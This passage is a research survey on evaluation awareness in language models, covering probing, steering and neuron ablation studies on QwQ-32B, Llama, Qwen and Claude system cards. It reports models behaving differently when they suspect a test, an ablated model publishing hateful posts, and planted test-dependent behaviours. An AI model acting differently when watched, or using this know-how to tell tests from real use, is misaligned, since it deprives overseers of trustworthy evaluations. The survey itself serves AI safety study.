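Only one of the 15 correlations between these scores was statistically significant. Models that were better at sorting transcripts were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests ($\rho=-0.79$), and model size did not explain this. Sorting ability had no clear relationship with the probe score ($\rho=-0.11$). With 32 to 36 models per comparison, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the data rule out a strong link between sorting ability and the probe score but not a weak one.

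Much of the ability to sort test prompts from real ones seems to depend on format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, such as real requests written like benchmark questions, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is almost chance. Rewriting another set of test and real prompts lowered the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original prompts still separated the rewritten ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the information was still readable when the model's answers no longer reflected it.

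Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction that contrasts evaluation with deployment (ordinary use). This affected three tasks, while matched random vectors reproduced none of the effects:

- The model became worse at sorting transcripts, with AUROC falling by up to 0.123.
- On a second sorting task, it labelled every deployment prompt an evaluation.
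- The success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points in either direction.

The random vectors make general disturbance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that steering worked by changing the model's awareness of being evaluated. The model could have labelled everything an evaluation because steering biased it towards that answer. Steering towards "evaluation" also made the model comply more with harmful requests, but it should have complied less if recognising a test made it more careful.

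### Direct and mediated effects

An intervention can change behaviour through awareness, which is a mediated effect, or by another route, which is a direct effect. Suppose an intervention of strength $d$ changes awareness by $\alpha d$, and each unit of awareness changes the refusal rate by $\beta$. If the intervention also changes refusals directly by $\gamma d$, the total change is

$$\Delta_{\text{refusal}}=(\alpha\beta+\gamma)\,d$$

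With $d=1$, $\alpha\beta=-2$ and $\gamma=-8$, refusals fall by 10 percentage points, but only 2 of those points pass through awareness. If we swap the two values, the total is the same but 8 points pass through awareness. We cannot distinguish these cases by measuring awareness and refusals before and after the intervention, even if both fall every time.

A direct effect on refusals is plausible. Safety tests contain many harmful requests, so a direction that separates tests from ordinary prompts may partly represent harmfulness. Steering vectors for quite different properties can also overlap with the direction that controls refusal.

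### Neurons that are active when a model suspects a test

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these routes in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Most of their experiments used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba with about 1.77 million MLP neurons.

Feng and colleagues first had the model attempt 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents. A judge found 147 sentences in which the model suspected a test. For each neuron, they compared its average activation in those sentences with its average in the rest of the same reasoning, and divided the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They then ranked all the neurons by the absolute value of this score. Only 3 of the 147 sentences contained explicit refusal wording, so the method wasn't simply selecting neurons for writing refusals.

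Feng and colleagues then ablated the top-ranked neurons by fixing each at its average activation outside those sentences. In the main combinations of model and benchmark, stated awareness ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% before ablation. Ablating 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reduced it to at most 1.4%, while ablating random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Ablating the neurons selected on AgentHarm also reduced stated awareness on other benchmarks. Even with 30,000 neurons ablated, QwQ-32B's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 83.9%, compared with 84.0% before, so the model was not generally damaged.

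A fall in stated awareness might only mean that the model had stopped writing about tests. Of 20 highly ranked neurons that Feng and colleagues examined, nine mainly promoted or suppressed words such as "test" and "testing". The researchers therefore also used a probe, trained on a separate set of texts, that distinguished testing from deployment with an AUROC of 0.814.

They ran the same recorded text through the original and ablated models to keep the wording from affecting the result. On 262 passages of stated awareness, ablating 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe score by 4.09 units, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. On the prompts alone, the score fell by 1.98 units for selected neurons and 1.07 for random ones, so more than half of the effect on prompts could come from replacing so many neurons.

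The probe result is evidence that the ablation weakened an internal signal as well as the remarks. However, the probe uses activations from just before the last layer, and its direction comes from the difference between answering "Testing" and "Deployment". Neurons that promote test-related words could therefore affect the probe result even if they have little to do with recognizing tests.

Training also affects the two measures differently. In Olmo3-32B, Heidari and colleagues found almost the same probe direction at each stage after the first round of fine-tuning (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). Feng and colleagues compared similar checkpoints and found much more stated awareness, and more neurons strongly associated with it, after the final stage, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model can therefore start to mention tests much more often while the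 probe direction stays nearly fixed.

### The same fall in refusals with different amounts of stated awareness

Ablating the neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. Earlier steering experiments had found the same combination, and it is tempting to conclude that the model refuses less because it no longer suspects a test. Feng and colleagues compared their ablation with steering towards deployment on AgentHarm:

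| Intervention | Stated awareness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| Steering towards deployment | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| Ablating 10,000 selected neurons | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Steering and ablation reduced refusals by similar amounts, but steering barely changed stated awareness, while ablation almost eliminated it. Ablating only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced stated awareness but left refusals almost unchanged.

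The next experiment used SorryBench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Feng and colleagues selected requests for which QwQ-32B's replies did not mention being tested, either before or after the ablation. If the ablation affected refusals only by removing such mentions, the refusal rate on these requests should have stayed the same. Instead, ablating 30,000 neurons lowered it from 56.5% to 46.4%. Ablating random neurons lowered it to 54.5%, so general disruption to the model may account for about 2 of the 10 percentage points.

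By contrast, the original model refused in 93.5% of the replies that did mention a test. Awareness may not explain this high rate, because the most blatantly harmful requests may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. When Feng and colleagues kept the text up to the first mention of a test and ablated the neurons only for the rest of the reply, refusals fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. They treat this result with caution because refusals were already close to their ceiling.

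### Dividing up the fall in refusals

Feng and colleagues consider three routes from the ablation to refusals:

- The model no longer reads its own remark about a test when it writes the answer.
- The ablation weakens the model's internal recognition of the test.
- The neurons themselves add to the refusal direction, and the ablation changes that contribution.

To isolate the third route, they designed an ablation that preserves the refusal component. At each layer they took the difference between the average activations for requests that the model usually refuses and requests that it usually answers, and scaled it to length one. If $\hat r$ is this direction, $o$ is the MLP block's original output and $\Delta$ is the change that the ordinary ablation makes to it, the new output is

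$$u=o+\Delta-(\hat r\cdot\Delta)\,\hat r$$

The last term removes the part of the change that lies along the refusal direction. For example, if $\hat r=(1,0)$ and the ablation would change the output by $(-3,2)$, the change becomes $(0,2)$. Stated awareness stayed close to zero with this version, but the model refused more often than after the ordinary ablation.

In one AgentHarm task, a user asked for hateful social media posts about refugees. The unaltered model wrote that the request might be a test and refused. After the ordinary ablation, it used the benchmark's simulated tools to publish the posts. When the ablation preserved the refusal component, the model refused again but didn't mention a test.

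The calculation compares the refusal rates on SorryBench with no intervention ($\rho_A$), with the ordinary ablation ($\rho_B$) and with the refusal component preserved ($\rho_C$). Let $a_q$ and $c_q$ be 1 if the model refuses in reply $q$ under the first and third conditions, and 0 otherwise. If $V$ contains the replies that mentioned a test before any intervention, and $n$ is the total number of replies, then

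$$\rho_B-\rho_A=\frac1n\sum_{q\in V}(c_q-a_q)+\frac1n\sum_{q\notin V}(c_q-a_q)+(\rho_B-\rho_C)$$

The first two terms add up to $\rho_C-\rho_A$, the change that remains when the refusal component is preserved. The last term is the extra fall when that component is not preserved.

With 10,000 neurons, the three refusal rates were 59.7%, 54.0% and 57.3%. The ordinary ablation therefore lowered refusals by 5.7 points, and preserving the refusal component restored 3.3 of them. Of the remaining 2.4 points, about 0.2 came from replies that had mentioned a test and 2.2 from the others. Feng and colleagues report the shares for three sizes of ablation, with 95% intervals in brackets:

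| Neurons ablated | Change in refusals (points) | Replies that had mentioned a test | Other replies | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | −5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | −9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

By the central estimates, losing the remarks therefore explains at most about 4% to 10% of the fall. These shares are small partly because only 108 of the 1,320 original replies mentioned a test. The fall per reply was also not much larger for those replies. With 10,000 neurons and the refusal component preserved, it was about 3 points, compared with 2.4 for the others.

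Feng and colleagues treat the share for other replies, 39% to 47%, as an upper limit on how much internal awareness matters. The share also includes any other effect of the ablation, such as general disturbance or changes to refusal that a single direction per layer does not capture.

The neurons' weights offer separate evidence for the refusal component. Feng and colleagues compared the direction in which each neuron writes with the refusal direction in its layer. Strong alignment was 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. But only 111 of the top 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned, so a small minority may produce much of the direct effect.

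It is still unclear what "direct" means here. If a neuron becomes active because the model recognises a test, and its output then promotes refusal, awareness affects behaviour through the refusal component. If the neuron instead responds to the harmfulness of the request, it could promote both suspicion and refusal without awareness causing the refusal. The decomposition cannot distinguish these explanations. It would help to vary the signs of a test while keeping the request equally harmful, and check whether the neurons' activity changes.

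### Planting a behaviour that depends on awareness

Refusal is an awkward behaviour to use for this purpose because a model has many reasons to refuse. Hua, Qin and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), instead trained a model to change a behaviour unrelated to safety when it is being tested. They first trained it on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The documents also described a cue that always signals a test. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for using type hints in evaluations.

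The researchers therefore knew that the model should write fewer type hints if it treated a prompt as ordinary use. Steering made it write fewer even when the cue was present.

The steering vector came from the original model, before the extra training. This makes a direct effect less likely than in the refusal experiments, because the original model had not yet learned to associate tests with type hints. The vector most likely changed something the model already used to distinguish tests, and its learned use of type hints changed as a result. The vector might instead reduce type hints in any model. Steering the original model on the same coding tasks would test this.

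*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) extends work on a planted behaviour by splitting the steering direction into two parts, one for recognising the situation and one for choosing the action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it would in a test, without a proportional increase in remarks about tests. This is evidence that recognition can affect behaviour without the model stating it. The study also found that such remarks reinforce the change in behaviour when they occur. In QwQ-32B the remarks seemed to matter little, so their importance may differ between models and behaviours.

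Planted behaviours can also test whether a probe works on individual prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign provides the missing label for each prompt. The study then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods, which all came from the original model and had no information about the sign's new meaning, predicted it reliably.

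This is a harder test than separating benchmark prompts from chat messages, which a probe can do by detecting topic or style. It also shows that a direction can be useful for steering but poor for detection. The direction that Hua and colleagues built from 16 pairs of prompts was the study's most effective for steering, but it did not reliably identify which replies would contain the sign.

The label is imperfect, however. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), the sign appeared in 90.8% of answers to MMLU exam questions but in none of the answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In 14.0% of its replies to HarmBench, the original model had remarked that the request might be a test. The sign therefore mostly marks questions that look like an exam, and its absence doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a safety test. When the system prompt described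 the conversation as an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers, so telling the model explicitly that it is being tested can also produce the sign.

### Inhibition tests in Claude

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a similar experiment on a released model that nobody had deliberately trained to show the behaviour. Researchers subtracted four directions related to evaluation awareness, one at a time, at a strength low enough to keep the replies normal. The controls were directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

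Only one of the four directions, which contrasts an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation, clearly increased misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits. It also reduced stated awareness. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

In the rest of the battery, by contrast, the model still almost never misbehaved when tempted to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, even where its stated awareness fell substantially. Deception on instruction and sycophancy also stayed near zero, and accuracy on biology questions did not change. These scores had plenty of room to rise, so the results are evidence against the idea that the model behaved well only because it recognised them as tests.

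That evidence is limited by how much awareness remained. To estimate awareness in the blackmail test, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each reply and used another model to describe the activations at each token. A reply counted as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, awareness fell substantially but stayed fairly high. But the rule is very sensitive to errors. If the method wrongly flagged 2% of tokens independently, about 64% of replies with no awareness would count as aware.

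Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than the tests suggest, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would also do so with real users. The results from QwQ-32B suggest a third explanation. The direction may overlap with refusal, so that inhibiting it weakens refusal directly. This would fit the finding that the largest effects were on requests the model should refuse. Inhibiting the direction while preserving its refusal component would test this explanation.

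Baek and colleagues add that even when a model behaves differently because it is aware of being observed, it might do so either to protect its goals or to give researchers what they seem to want. In GPT-OSS-20B, features associated with ratings were 75% more active when a prompt said that conversations could be used for training, while features associated with getting caught were only 7% more active. Baek and colleagues still conclude that current probing and steering methods cannot separate the two motives.

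Later system cards report similar results. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that inhibition again increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model stated awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes only modest effects on behaviour so far.

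The directions do not transfer well to other models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of the methods from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A different method had stood out in Opus 4.6. A new direction could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength whether awareness went up or down. If harm depended only on awareness, raising and lowering awareness should have had opposite effects on harm.
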